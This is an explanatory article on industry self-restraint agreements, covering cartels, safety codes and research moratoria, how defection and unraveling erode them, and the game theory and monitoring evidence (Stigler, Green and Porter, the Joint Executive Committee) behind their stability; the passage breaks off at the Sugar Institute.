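# Industry self-restraint agreements and how defection erodes them

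## What an industry self-restraint agreement is

An industry self-restraint agreement is a promise among competitors to give up something profitable, such as a line of research, part of their output, or an effective kind of advertising, when no law requires it. Distillers, film studios, chemical manufacturers and molecular biologists have all made such agreements, and AI companies have made similar pledges since 2023. These agreements are hard to sustain because each party would usually do best by breaking the promise while everyone else kept it. Some have lasted for decades anyway, while others fell apart within months.

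In an industry self-restraint agreement, or *self-restraint pact*, competitors agree, without being legally required to, that each will give up something profitable. *Defection* is any departure from the pact for private gain, whether secret or open.

The closest established term is industry self-regulation, which is broader. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reviewed 23 schemes in *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), which covers any group of firms that agree to follow rules they set themselves. This includes complaint services and quality labels, which may demand almost nothing of members, whereas a self-restraint agreement requires them to give something up.

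### Law, contracts, company policy and coincidence

An industry self-restraint agreement binds only the firms that join it, and only while they stay, whereas a law also binds firms that dislike it and firms founded after it passed. The OECD reports that some governments make membership of a financial-services scheme a condition of an operating licence. A firm that can lose its licence for breaking the scheme's rules is bound almost as it would be by law. More often the government is less directly involved. Industries adopt rules in the hope of avoiding harsher ones, and the threat of regulation gives members a reason to comply, but the industry still sets the rules and does most of the enforcement.

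Members of a pact usually cannot take a defector to court. In that situation, according to Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), each party decides for itself whether to continue, and it stops if and only if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing (the future gains, discounted because they come later). Making a pact legal does not by itself make it enforceable. Before the Second World War, many international cartels, groups of producers that jointly fix prices or limit output, assumed that their contracts were lawful but that no court would enforce them, according to Levenstein and Suslow's survey of the empirical research, *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006).

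In Finland, cartels were legal until the early 1990s and could register with the state. Some members probably believed that registration made their contracts enforceable. *Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) found from the register's files that hardly any of them tested this in court. The only known suit that ended in damages, in the early 1980s, was the main reason for a tougher competition law in 1988.

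A firm's own policy differs from a pact because the firm's reasons do not depend on its rivals. A distiller that stays off television because its owner finds such advertising vulgar has no partner who could defect. Firms look for a pact when acting alone achieves too little. Barnett and King argue in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the firms in an industry often share one reputation, since the public cannot tell the careful from the careless. They cite research showing that when one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1 percent on average, and that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. A firm in that position needs its rivals to behave well, and its own policy cannot make them do so. A firm that announces it will hold back for as long as its rivals do falls between the two cases, and if several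 firms announce this at once, they may have formed a pact.

Rivals can also hold back in parallel without agreeing to anything. Two petrol stations facing each other across a remote junction may both keep their prices high because each knows the other would match a cut within the hour. American courts call this tacit collusion and do not treat it as an agreement. *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act* (2017), an article on the main US antitrust statute, quotes the Supreme Court's 2007 reasoning that parallel conduct is consistent with a conspiracy, but just as consistent with each firm sensibly pursuing its own interest. The effect on prices can be the same as a cartel's, as Levenstein and Suslow point out. But the petrol stations have no stated rule that one could accuse the other of breaking, or that they could meet to amend when costs change.

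### Four families of pact

In a research moratorium, scientists or laboratories postpone a class of experiments until someone has judged the risks. The best-known example is the 1974 moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. The participants mostly gave up time, and with it the chance to publish first.

Safety programs commit the firms in a hazardous industry to a common code for running their plants. The chemical industry's Responsible Care is the most studied example. King and Lenox recount in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the main US trade association launched it in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster had badly damaged the industry's reputation, and made it a condition of membership for its roughly 180 firms.

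Advertising and content codes prohibit material that would sell. American distillers kept spirits advertising off radio and television for decades, and Hollywood studios and comic-book publishers submitted their work to censors they paid. Many such codes still exist; the OECD's cases include codes on advertising food to children and age ratings for video games.

Output cartels are agreements to produce less or charge more. Salt producers formed the first known price-fixing cartel in the United States in the nineteenth century, and firms have since fixed the prices of sugar, steel, citric acid and many other goods.

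Cartels belong with the other self-restraint agreements because their members have the same incentive to defect. Once the members hold the price above the cost of making one more unit, each of them can profit by selling that unit, much as a chemical firm can save money by skipping a safety measure while the industry's reputation protects it. A cartel raises prices, whereas the other agreements at least aim at something the public might want, but this difference doesn't change the incentive. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes how the tuna and lobster fishermen of Port Lincoln, Australia, lowered their own catch limits and ended up with higher profits and a healthier fishery. Their agreement restricted output, as a cartel does, and a boat that lands more than its share gains just as a sugar refiner would by exceeding its quota.

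Cartels are also the best-measured pacts, because they deal in prices and quantities and because prosecutors and state registers have left hundreds of files on them. One sample that Levenstein and Suslow review contains 1,348 cases that the US Department of Justice brought between 1955 and 1997, whereas nobody has a comparable count of the films that studios decided not to make.

Evidence about one kind of agreement should be applied to another with care. Cartel members profit directly from their restraint through higher prices, whereas much of the benefit of a safety program goes to neighbours and workers who pay the firms nothing for it. This should make cartels easier to hold together than the other kinds of agreement. But most modern cartels have to hide from the law, while a safety program can meet in public.

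### How pacts erode

Defection takes several forms, and a pact can also lose its force without any member breaking a rule.

- *Secret cheating* is breaking the pact while appearing to keep it. A cartel member's executives agree on a price and then tell the sales force to undercut it.
- *Open exit* is leaving the pact, or breaking it, publicly. When war stopped the German bromine producers from exporting, and so from punishing anyone, Dow Chemical began selling in the regions that their agreement reserved for the Germans.
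- *Growth of outsiders* needs no defector at all. An *outsider* is a competitor, present or new, that never joined, and it was too easy for outsiders to start making salt for the American salt cartels to last more than a year or two each.
- *Nominal membership* is joining without complying. A chemical firm could sign up to Responsible Care and change little at its plants, and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.
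- *Quiet weakening of the rules* leaves everyone in compliance with less. Comics publishers loosened their code in 1971 so that stories could deal with drugs.

A pact can be weakened before it takes effect, because drafters may have to water down the rules to win the industry's support. The OECD lists this problem among the main challenges of self-regulation. Responsible Care's pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify an amount. King and Lenox observe that a firm could meet it by using less paper in its offices.

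*Free riding* is benefiting from others' restraint without practicing restraint oneself. Firms outside the pact do this openly, saving the expense of complying while still escaping the regulation that the pact wards off. Firms that are members in name only do the same, and also share the pact's good reputation.

The worst outcome is *unraveling*, a chain of defections in which each makes the next more attractive. When one firm leaves, the pact covers less of the industry and achieves less, and the remaining members face a rival free to take their customers. The member with the weakest reasons for staying leaves next. Defection doesn't always lead to unraveling. The Sugar Institute, the American sugar refiners' trade association, heard accusations of cheating somewhat as a court would. Outside the South, its members either ignored violations or matched them, and no general price war followed.

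The distinction between these forms matters because their remedies differ. Inspectors can catch a member who cheats secretly, but they have no right to enter the factory of a company outside the agreement. Levenstein and Suslow conclude from the case histories that new competitors and failed bargaining among members ended cartels more often than cheating did, though economists had long considered cheating the main danger.

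### Lasting and working are different things

A pact's success can mean that it survived or that it changed what its members did. Researchers mostly report how long pacts lasted, because dates are easier to find than effects. But some cartels existed on paper for years with little lasting effect on prices, and an official British survey of cartel agreements found that members in some industries had carried out the terms only partly or not at all.

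Perfect compliance can mislead in the same way. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this point about treaties between states in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them after rehearsals are cut by 75 percent, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and a treaty that requires little will have few violators. The important measure is a treaty's depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far it requires the parties to depart from what they would have done without it.

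The more an agreement requires its members to change their behavior, the stronger the threat of punishment needed to sustain it. In their worked example, two countries would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement, and both care almost as much about the next period as about the present one. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of much more than 37 percent. A long and peaceful record may therefore only mean that an agreement required little of its members, while a pact that lasted for months, like the recombinant DNA moratorium, can have changed behavior a good deal.

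Whether a program changes its members' behavior is a separate question from whether it benefits them. Barnett and King note that for several well-known programs, researchers found no evidence that members had reduced their harmful practices, but did find that the program had benefited firms in the industry. Shareholders could reasonably call such a program a success even though people living near the plants would not.

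How long a cartel survives is not always clear. Cartels often break down and form again, and an observer then has to decide whether to count one long cartel or two short ones. A price war may mark the end of a cartel, or it may be the punishment that keeps members complying with the agreement.

### Which pacts left a record

The pacts that researchers can study are not a random sample of the pacts that competitors have made. Prosecutors chose many of the cartels, and historians chose others where firms had kept their papers and the story was good. This selection affects estimates of how long cartels last. In the large samples that Levenstein and Suslow compare, average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. In the 19 industries with detailed case studies, the average was 14 years but the median was only six, because a few very long-lived cartels, such as the De Beers diamond cartel, pull the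 average up.

Scholars have disagreed about how studying only prosecuted cartels biases estimates of how long cartels last. Some argue that the cartels which escape detection are the durable ones, so the known cases make cartels look too fragile. Others reply that many cartels collapse before any authority notices them, so the known cases make cartels look too durable. In *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, Harrington and Wei show mathematically that there is no bias if every cartel faces the same yearly chance of collapse and the same chance of discovery, because the authorities then catch the same fraction of cartels at every age. Bias appears when cartels differ in these chances, as they surely do, but it is modest. After correcting for it, they estimate a 17 percent chance each year that a cartel collapses or gets caught, which corresponds to an average life of about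 six years if the chance is the same for all cartels.

Finland's register allows a partial check, since the firms in it had no need to hide their agreements. Hyytinen and colleagues found that 134 of 193 manufacturing industries had at least one nationwide cartel at some point between 1951 and 1990. Their model, which estimates what the register missed, implies that nearly all of Finnish manufacturing had cartels by the end of the period, and that these cartels tended to persist. Such agreements may therefore be common and durable where nobody prosecutes them.

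No such correction exists for the other families. The OECD's review left out areas in which self-regulation had not been effective, and nobody had independently evaluated most of the schemes it included. The record of moratoria is probably more skewed. The 1974 moratorium is famous partly because scientists complied with it, while a call for a pause that everyone ignored may survive only as an unpublished letter. Such cases can show that a mechanism can hold a pact together, but they are poor evidence of how often it does.

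### The question about obedient AI

An *obedient AI* does what its owner intends and has no aims of its own. Its owner is the person, firm or other body whose instructions it follows. Suppose that several competitors each own an obedient AI and agree to refrain from something. Each would gain by ordering its AI to break the agreement while the others kept to it, and the AI would obey that order like any other. Could the owners still make the agreement last?

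## When keeping the agreement pays

In a simple example, two competitors have agreed to hold back, and each must decide whether to keep the agreement without seeing the other's choice. The table gives one competitor's profit for this period, and the other faces the same figures.

| | The other restrains | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| This party restrains | 10 | 1 |
| This party defects | 16 | 4 |

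Defecting pays more whether the other party keeps the agreement (16 rather than 10) or breaks it (4 rather than 1). So both defect and earn 4, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept their word. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story of two arrested accomplices that gave the *prisoner's dilemma* its name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the argument for defecting requires only that each party know its own payoffs. Neither has to distrust the other, since a party certain of the other's honesty would still earn more by defecting.

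### Today's gain against later losses

Competitors usually face the same choice again next month or next year, when each can respond to what the other did before. R is the profit per period under restraint (10), D is the profit of a lone defector (16), and N is each party's profit after the pact has collapsed (4). The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to next period's profit relative to this period's.

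Suppose that both parties restrain until one of them defects, and that from the next period on both defect forever. A party that keeps the pact can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ),

while a party that defects now can expect

D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN/(1 − δ).

Keeping the pact pays at least as well when

δ ≥ (D − R)/(D − N).

In the example, the lowest discount factor at which the agreement holds is 6/12, or 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, restraint is worth 100 and defection 52. At 0.4, restraint is worth about 16.7 and defection 18.7, so the agreement fails. These figures illustrate Telser's rule, because a firm that defects gains 6 now and loses 6 in every later period.

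James Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) is the classic treatment of this kind of threat, in which one defection ends cooperation for good. The threat is credible because once each party expects the others to defect, its best reply is to defect too.

A threshold of 0.5 is easy to meet. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) explains that a firm that can borrow and lend freely has a discount factor of 1/(1 + the interest rate). With one-year periods, a factor of 0.5 means an interest rate of 100 percent, while a firm that borrows at 10 percent has a factor of about 0.91. If the example described most industries, nearly every pact would hold. Ordinary impatience therefore poorly explains why pacts fail. The example's other assumptions are more suspect: the two parties are equal, retaliation is immediate and permanent, no end is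 in sight, and a defector gains only one good period.

### Softer and slower retaliation

Permanent retaliation also hurts the parties that carry it out. After a defection, both parties could go from 4 back to 10 by agreeing to start afresh, and a party that expects this has less to fear from defecting. If the parties return to restraint after two periods of retaliation, the threshold rises to 0.62. A single period at 4 never deters defection, because the defector gains 6 now and loses only 6 later.

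A gentler rule, tit for tat, begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). It had won both of his tournaments, in which game theorists submitted programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. In the example, tit for tat can hold the pact together only if the discount factor is at least 0.67, because a party that defects once and then returns to restraint gains 6 immediately and loses 9 in the next period, when it restrains alone. Tit for tat's reputation has declined since Axelrod's book. In a rerun that closely followed his design twenty years later, it finished fourteenth of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

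Firms in some industries can punish a defector more harshly than by returning to ordinary competition. Ivaldi and colleagues mention a European case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with a targeted rival's vessels. If retaliation held the defector's profit at 0 instead of 4, the threshold would fall to 6/16, or about 0.38. But the retaliating firms must be willing to bear the cost.

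Delay works in the defector's favor. Suppose there is a *detection lag* of four periods, meaning that four periods pass between the defection and the others' response. The defector earns 16 four times before falling to 4, and the condition becomes

δ⁴ ≥ (D − R)/(D − N) = 0.5,

which requires a discount factor of about 0.84. Ivaldi and colleagues get the same figure for two firms that fix their prices four periods ahead and so cannot respond sooner. At a factor of 0.9 the pact survives a lag of six periods but not seven. How members find out about a defection, and what they do when they are unsure whether one happened, are matters for the section on output cartels.

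Buyers can weaken a cartel by placing larger orders less often. The US government has bought vaccines in bulk, which gave manufacturers fewer and larger contracts to compete for. This made it more tempting to undercut rivals for each contract, and rivals had to wait longer for a chance to punish the winner.

### A future that may not come

The relationship can end because a party goes bankrupt or a new technology wipes out the market. This risk reduces the weight a party gives to the next period, just as impatience does. If there is a 20 percent chance in each period that the relationship ends before the next one, a party with a discount factor of 0.9 gives the next period a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

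With a discount factor of 0.72, the basic agreement still holds because the threshold is 0.5. It would also hold with a detection lag of two periods, but not three. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would hold with a lag of up to six. A risk or delay that would not break the agreement alone can therefore break it in combination with another.

A market that shrinks by 20 percent each period has the same effect as a 20 percent risk of ending. Growth has the opposite effect because it raises future profits, but Ivaldi and colleagues caution that growing markets also attract new competitors. A temporary boom makes defection more tempting. If profits double for one period, a defector gains 12 instead of 6 while the later punishment stays the same, so the threshold for that period rises to 0.67.

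### More parties, and unequal ones

Now let n firms sell the same product at the same cost, and let all customers buy from whoever is cheapest. Under the pact the firms share a total profit of 20 equally. A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole 20 for one period, after which a price war reduces everyone's profit to zero. With two firms, R is 10, D is 20 and N is 0, which again gives a threshold of 0.5. With ten firms, R is only 2 and the threshold is 18/20, or 0.9. The general formula is

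δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Each additional member reduces a firm's share of the cartel profit and increases what it can take from the others by defecting, so larger cartels are harder to sustain. Levenstein and Suslow present the equivalent condition, citing Jean Tirole's standard textbook, *The Theory of Industrial Organization* (1988). They also report that many successful cartels have operated in industries with numerous firms, almost always with the help of an industry association.

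The formula applies only where a defector can take all its rivals' business. A chemical firm that skips a safety measure saves the cost of that measure, however many other firms have signed the code. In a larger pact of this kind, though, a firm may have more hope that nobody will notice if it defects.

The members may also differ, so the condition has to hold for each one using its own figures, and the pact can fail if it doesn't hold for just one of them. Suppose one of the two competitors has lower costs and would still earn 9 per period after a collapse. Its threshold is then 6/7, or about 0.86, while its partner's is still 0.5. Ivaldi and colleagues show that a cartel can try to keep a low-cost firm in the agreement by giving it a larger market share, but each percentage point it gains makes the others more inclined to defect.

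### A gain that outlasts the punishment

The analysis so far has left out gains that a defector keeps after the others retaliate. A laboratory that breaks a research pause may gain a patent, and a firm that breaks an advertising code may win customers who stay. Let V be the present value of these lasting gains. At a discount factor of 0.9, defecting is worth 52 + V and restraint is worth 100, so the pact breaks once V exceeds 48.

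That equals 4.8 periods of profit under restraint, but the amount per period is smaller when spread over the future. If a defector's profit after the collapse settles at 9.4 instead of 4, defection is worthwhile. The defector then earns less in each later period than the 10 it had under the pact, but the one period at 16 makes up the difference.

Faster detection cannot solve this problem if the defector has already secured its gain when it is caught. In the extreme case, the defector drives its rivals out of the market and nobody is left to retaliate. Ivaldi and colleagues analyze a related danger, in which either firm may by luck make an innovation that eliminates the other, whether or not it has kept the agreement. This possibility shortens the agreement's expected life and makes cheating more attractive today. They conclude that price collusion is harder to sustain in innovative industries.

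### A known last period

Suppose the two competitors know that they will face the choice exactly ten times. In period ten, both defect because no later period remains in which to punish them. In period nine, both know that they will defect in period ten whatever happens now, so restraint earns no reward and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so both defect from the start. Without discounting, each earns 40 over the ten periods instead of 100.

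A pact can survive if its members are never sure that the current period is the last. If they know that the game will end by period 1,000, the argument for defecting still works, despite the large number of periods. A pact with a fixed end date may also last until then if its members will keep dealing with each other afterward, since they can still punish a defector elsewhere.

The logic is valid, but its assumptions are strong. Even after nine periods of restraint by both sides, each party must be certain that the other will reason its way to defection. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) examines what happens if one party thinks there is a small chance that the other simply plays tit for tat. The other party, if it is calculating, then has a reason to imitate tit for tat, because defecting would reveal this and both would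 defect from then on.

Kreps and colleagues proved that, however long the game, the number of periods with any defection stays below a limit that depends on the size of the doubt. With the example's payoffs and a one-in-ten doubt, their formula confines defection to roughly the last 60 periods, excluding equilibria that are worse for both parties than another equilibrium. They call the bound loose, so the real end phase may be much shorter. But the kind of doubt matters. If one party suspects that the other enjoys cooperating, but everyone knows that the first party does not, defection throughout remains the only equilibrium. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of periods can also make cooperation possible.

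Cooperation does unravel in the laboratory, but slowly. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) had students play up to 30 games, each with a new partner. In the treatment most favorable to cooperation, which had eight rounds and a modest temptation to defect, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90 percent while last-round cooperation dwindled. Subjects learned to cooperate until a chosen round and then defect, and they defected earlier as they gained experience.

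The experiment also tested a popular explanation, that people cooperate in longer games because they cannot reason back that many steps from the end. Embrey and colleagues compared a four-round game with mild temptation to defect and an eight-round game with strong temptation. They chose the payoffs so that players in both games needed the same confidence in their partner for cooperation to be worthwhile. Initial cooperation was about the same in both games. The extra rounds seem to matter because they make cooperation more valuable.

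Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, traced the success of cooperation in Axelrod's simulation to restrictions on which strategies could take part. In simulations without those restrictions, cooperation eventually died out, though partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first. A known end date therefore weakens a pact, but firms may still cooperate in its early years.

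### Restraint is one possible outcome among many

Even when the discount factor is above the threshold, restraint is not guaranteed. If each party expects the other to defect in every period, both will defect, and neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. Game theorists call this an equilibrium. Mutual restraint is another equilibrium, and there are many more.

According to the *folk theorem*, any combination of average profits that the parties could produce by some pattern of play can be sustained in equilibrium if they are patient enough and each gets more than the least to which the others could hold it. In the example that minimum is 4, because a party can always defect. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves this for all two-player games, and for games with more players under a technical condition,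 even when carrying out each punishment must also be in the punishers' interest.

Patient firms can sustain quite unfair agreements. Suppose one firm must show restraint in every period while the other may sell freely in every second period. The favored firm averages a payoff of 13 and the other 5.5. At a discount factor of 0.9 this is also an equilibrium, because the disadvantaged firm would get only 4 if it broke the agreement.

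The folk theorem shows that patient parties can sustain restraint. It does not show how likely they are to do so, and it gives no reason to expect a fair arrangement rather than an unfair one. Tirole called the multitude of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". It is also a practical problem for the members of a pact, because each must choose one arrangement and believe that the others have chosen the same one.

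Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects from 15 experimental papers. In the repeated games, chance decided after each round whether there would be another. By their seventh game, subjects cooperated in the first round 14 percent of the time when the threshold condition failed and 49 percent when it held. The condition clearly matters, but even when it held, about half of first-round choices were defections. In three treatments above the threshold with the same 87.5 percent chance of another round, first-round cooperation rates were 86, 35 and 30 percent.

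Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, found more cooperation in games that ended after a random number of rounds than in games of the same expected length with a known last round, as the theory predicts.

### Temptation and trust

Part of the variation comes from the profit of a party that restrains alone, which the threshold formula leaves out. This profit is 1 in the example, and changing it to −8 would leave the threshold at 0.5. But a party that isn't sure the other will keep the agreement has good reason to care about it.

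In the *assurance game*, also called the *stag hunt*, each party prefers restraint as long as the other restrains too. In the usual story, which goes back to Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a hunter gets 4 from a shared stag, 3 from a hare, and nothing from waiting for a stag while the partner chases hares. Neither hunter gains by abandoning a partner who stays. But a hunter may still chase a hare out of doubt, because the stag is the better choice only if the hunter is more than 75 percent sure that the partner will stay.

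The example becomes an assurance game if a lone defector earns 8 instead of 16. Each party then does best by matching the other, since restraint earns 10 rather than 8 when the other restrains, and defection earns 4 rather than 1 when the other defects. A party should restrain if it thinks the other is at least 60 percent likely to do so. If there are ten parties and a single defector spoils the restraint for everyone, each party needs to be at least 60 percent confident that all nine others will comply. If it treats their decisions as independent, it must be about 94 percent sure of each.

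Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something very like an assurance game. With the earlier values, a defector's profit of 16 and a discount factor of 0.9, each party now chooses once between two plans, either restraining until the other defects or always defecting.

| Plan | The other restrains until a defection | The other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain until a defection | 100 | 37 |
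| Always defect | 52 | 40 |

Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, and a party needs only about 6 percent confidence that the other will restrain itself to prefer it. At a discount factor of 0.55, still above the threshold, the necessary confidence is 69 percent. It falls to 50 percent at a factor of 0.6, but if restraining alone meant a loss of 8, the factor would have to be 0.75 to keep it at 50 percent. In practice, a pact needs to do more than barely meet the threshold, since Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only in games where cooperating remained worthwhile despite considerable doubt about the other player.

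Temptation and mistrust need different remedies. In an assurance game, one party can solve the problem by visibly restraining itself first, because the other then has no reason not to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, going first only gives the other party its payoff of 16. David Hume described two farmers in this position, whose corn ripens on different days. Each would gain from the other's help, but the one whose corn ripens later expects no help in return, so he gives none, and both lose their harvests.

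## Secret cheating and monitoring: output cartels

The calculations so far assume that the members of a pact eventually find out when one of them defects, but the members of a cartel may never be sure. A seller that gives one customer a discount will hide it if it can, and its rivals notice only that a few of their customers have gone elsewhere, which sometimes happens even when no one has cheated. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, made this the central problem of collusion. He assumed that the firms in an industry with few sellers would like to raise prices together, and asked when they could police an agreement to do so.

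### Inferring a discount from lost customers

Small buyers pose little threat to a cartel, because a seller has to give secret discounts to many of them to gain much. If rivals have a 1 percent chance of discovering each discount, a seller that gives 100 has a 63 percent chance of being caught, and one that gives 1,000 is almost certain to be. Secret discounts therefore go to a few large buyers.

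A seller learns little by asking buyers about rivals' discounts. Some buyers reveal a real discount so that other sellers will match it, and some invent one for the same purpose. Levenstein and Suslow mention customers of a rayon cartel who spread rumors of cheating, hoping to cause real cheating. In Stigler's model, the seller therefore watches where its customers go instead.

Suppose ten sellers share 100 large buyers, and each buyer has a 90 percent chance of staying with its usual supplier in any round of purchases. A seller with ten regular customers loses one per round on average, but by chance it loses two or more about a quarter of the time. In Stigler's model, it suspects cheating only if its losses are unusually high and a single rival has picked up unusually many of the lost customers. Both happen together about one time in ten when nobody has cheated. Under this rule, a cheat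 can take extra business from each rival equal to 5.4 percent of the cheat's normal sales without arousing suspicion, or about 50 percent from all nine rivals. If the nine pool their information, the cheat's undetected gain falls to about 29 percent.

More sellers make cheating more attractive, since a cheater can take a few sales from each of more rivals. More buyers have the opposite effect, because chance shifts in sales average out over more customers. When the number of buyers rises from 100 to 400, the gain from each rival falls from 5.4 to 2.4 percent. A cartel is hardest to police when it sells to a few big customers who often switch sellers.

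New customers are harder still to monitor, because they have no usual supplier to leave. Suppose ten new buyers join 100 established ones each round. A cheating seller can then raise its sales by about 6 percent undetected if there are two sellers, and by 25 percent if there are twenty, even when its rivals pool what they know. In construction, nearly every large job has a new buyer. Sales to public buyers who open sealed bids and announce every price are the easiest to monitor, because the cartel's members can see whether anyone undercut the agreed price.

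Members can also wait for more evidence. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares them to a dice player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20. An honest die would produce a result that bad about one time in twelve, but would almost never produce 400 losses in 1,000 rounds. Some of the detection lag is therefore the time members need to become confident, and the cheat keeps profiting while they gather evidence.

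Stigler thought fixed market shares were probably the best remedy. A seller that must compensate the other members for any sales above its share has no reason to give discounts. Assigning each buyer to one seller works almost as well. Where neither is possible and detection is poor, the members can hold prices only slightly above the competitive level, so that cheating gains them little. Such a cartel may look well disciplined because it requires very little of its members, as Downs and colleagues argued about treaties.

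His evidence was thin, and he admitted that it did not strongly support the theory. In American steel in 1939, average discounts from list prices ranged from 0.9 percent on cold-finished bars to 8.8 percent on cold-rolled strip, and they tended to be larger where production was less concentrated. Later evidence on his prediction about large buyers is mixed. One study of American export cartels found that those with larger buyers dissolved sooner, but Coca-Cola, Mars and Procter & Gamble all bought citric acid from a cartel that lasted about four years. Some large buyers prefer a cartel if it charges their smaller competitors more. In the Netherlands, a group of large road builders colluded with their bitumen suppliers to get a bigger rebate than other builders.

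### Price wars without cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, asked whether a cartel could survive if its members never found out who had cheated, or whether anyone had. In their model, each firm chooses its output in private, but all firms see the market price. That price depends on their total output and on demand, which fluctuates in ways no firm can observe directly. A low price may therefore result from weak demand or from a firm selling too much.

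The members can still hold output down by agreeing on a *trigger price* and following three rules.

1. Everyone restricts output as long as the price stays at or above the trigger.
2. If the price falls below it, everyone returns to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, whatever the price does in the meantime.
3. When those periods are over, everyone restricts output again.

A firm that sells more than the agreement allows earns more today, but it also makes a price war more likely. The agreement holds if the firm expects to lose at least as much from the added risk as it gains from the extra sales.

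In the earlier example, a member earns 10 under restraint, 16 if it alone defects and 4 in a price war, and its discount factor δ is 0.9. Suppose the price falls below the trigger in 10 percent of periods when everyone complies, and in 50 percent when one member cheats. Cheating then earns a member an extra 6 immediately and raises the chance of a price war by 40 percentage points. A four-period war costs each member about 14.2 in present value, and 40 percent of that is 5.7, which is too little to deter cheating. A five-period war costs 16.2, and 40 percent of that is 6.5, which is enough.

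Green and Porter's formula gives the value of the whole arrangement. Let q be the chance of a price war in a period when everyone complies, and L the length of a war. With R and N again standing for profit under restraint and profit in a price war, a member's expected discounted profit is

N/(1 − δ) + (R − N)/(1 − δ + q(δ − δ^(L+1))).

With q at 0.1 and L at 5, this comes to about 84. The members would earn 100 if they could see one another's output, and 40 with no agreement. They lose the other 16 even though none of them ever cheats, because low prices that occur by chance keep them in price wars about a third of the time. If low prices occurred without cheating in 20 percent of periods instead of 10, and cheating still produced them in 50 percent, even a permanent price war would not deter cheating and the cartel would fail.

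Cartel members fight price wars even though, in equilibrium, each knows that the others have complied and that weak demand caused the low price. If low prices went unpunished, each member would start to sell more. Stigler had seen price wars as a sign that a cartel was falling apart, but Green and Porter showed that recurring price wars can also help sustain one.

The model fits only industries where conditions are stable and firms compete only through the quantity they sell, cannot single out a suspect for punishment, and lack accurate figures on each other's market shares. Where firms have divided a market into territories, for example, each can quickly detect a rival selling in its own territory, and no price war need ever occur. Green and Porter called the model's direct applicability severely limited, but they thought it suited the American railroads of the 1880s rather well.

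### The Joint Executive Committee

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of railroads that carried freight, much of it grain, from Chicago to the East Coast. It began in 1879, before the United States had a federal antitrust law, and operated openly. Porter tested the theory on its weekly records from 1880 to 1886 in *A Study of Cartel Stability* (1983). He estimated demand for grain shipments together with an equation for the railroads' pricing, which could switch between a cooperative and a competitive pattern. The data clearly rejected the alternative that costs and demand explained all the movement in rates, with no switching. In cooperative weeks, rates were about 66 percent higher than they would otherwise have been and shipments about 33 percent lower, so the railroads earned roughly 11 percent more revenue.

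Green and Porter calculated that, in their model, estimates like these imply about a 2.5 percent chance of triggering a price war in each cooperative week, with each war lasting ten weeks. The railroads would therefore have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of the time at war.

Porter's test shows that the railroads' conduct changed back and forth, but it is much weaker evidence about why. In 1965, the economist Paul MacAvoy had studied the same railroads and concluded that their cartels failed because nobody could stop the members from cheating. Levenstein and Suslow complain that later writers lost sight of this point in their eagerness to learn from the Committee's success. Among the 19 industries whose case histories they compare, the Midwestern railroads had the least stable cartels, which lasted 1.7 years on average.

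Some of the rate cuts have other explanations. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* finds that the approach of spring, when ships on the Great Lakes began to compete for the grain, helps explain when the railroads lowered their official rates. Unexpected changes in demand also mattered, as Green and Porter's theory suggests, but so did the entry of new railroads. Grain brokers also learned to store their grain in Chicago and wait for the next price war, which probably made it harder for the railroads to tell weak demand from cheating.

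### The Sugar Institute

The American sugar refiners talked every week, unlike the firms in Green and Porter's model, which never discuss what went wrong. *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) draws on detailed notes of the meetings at which members of the Sugar Institute, founded in the late 1920s, ran their agreement.

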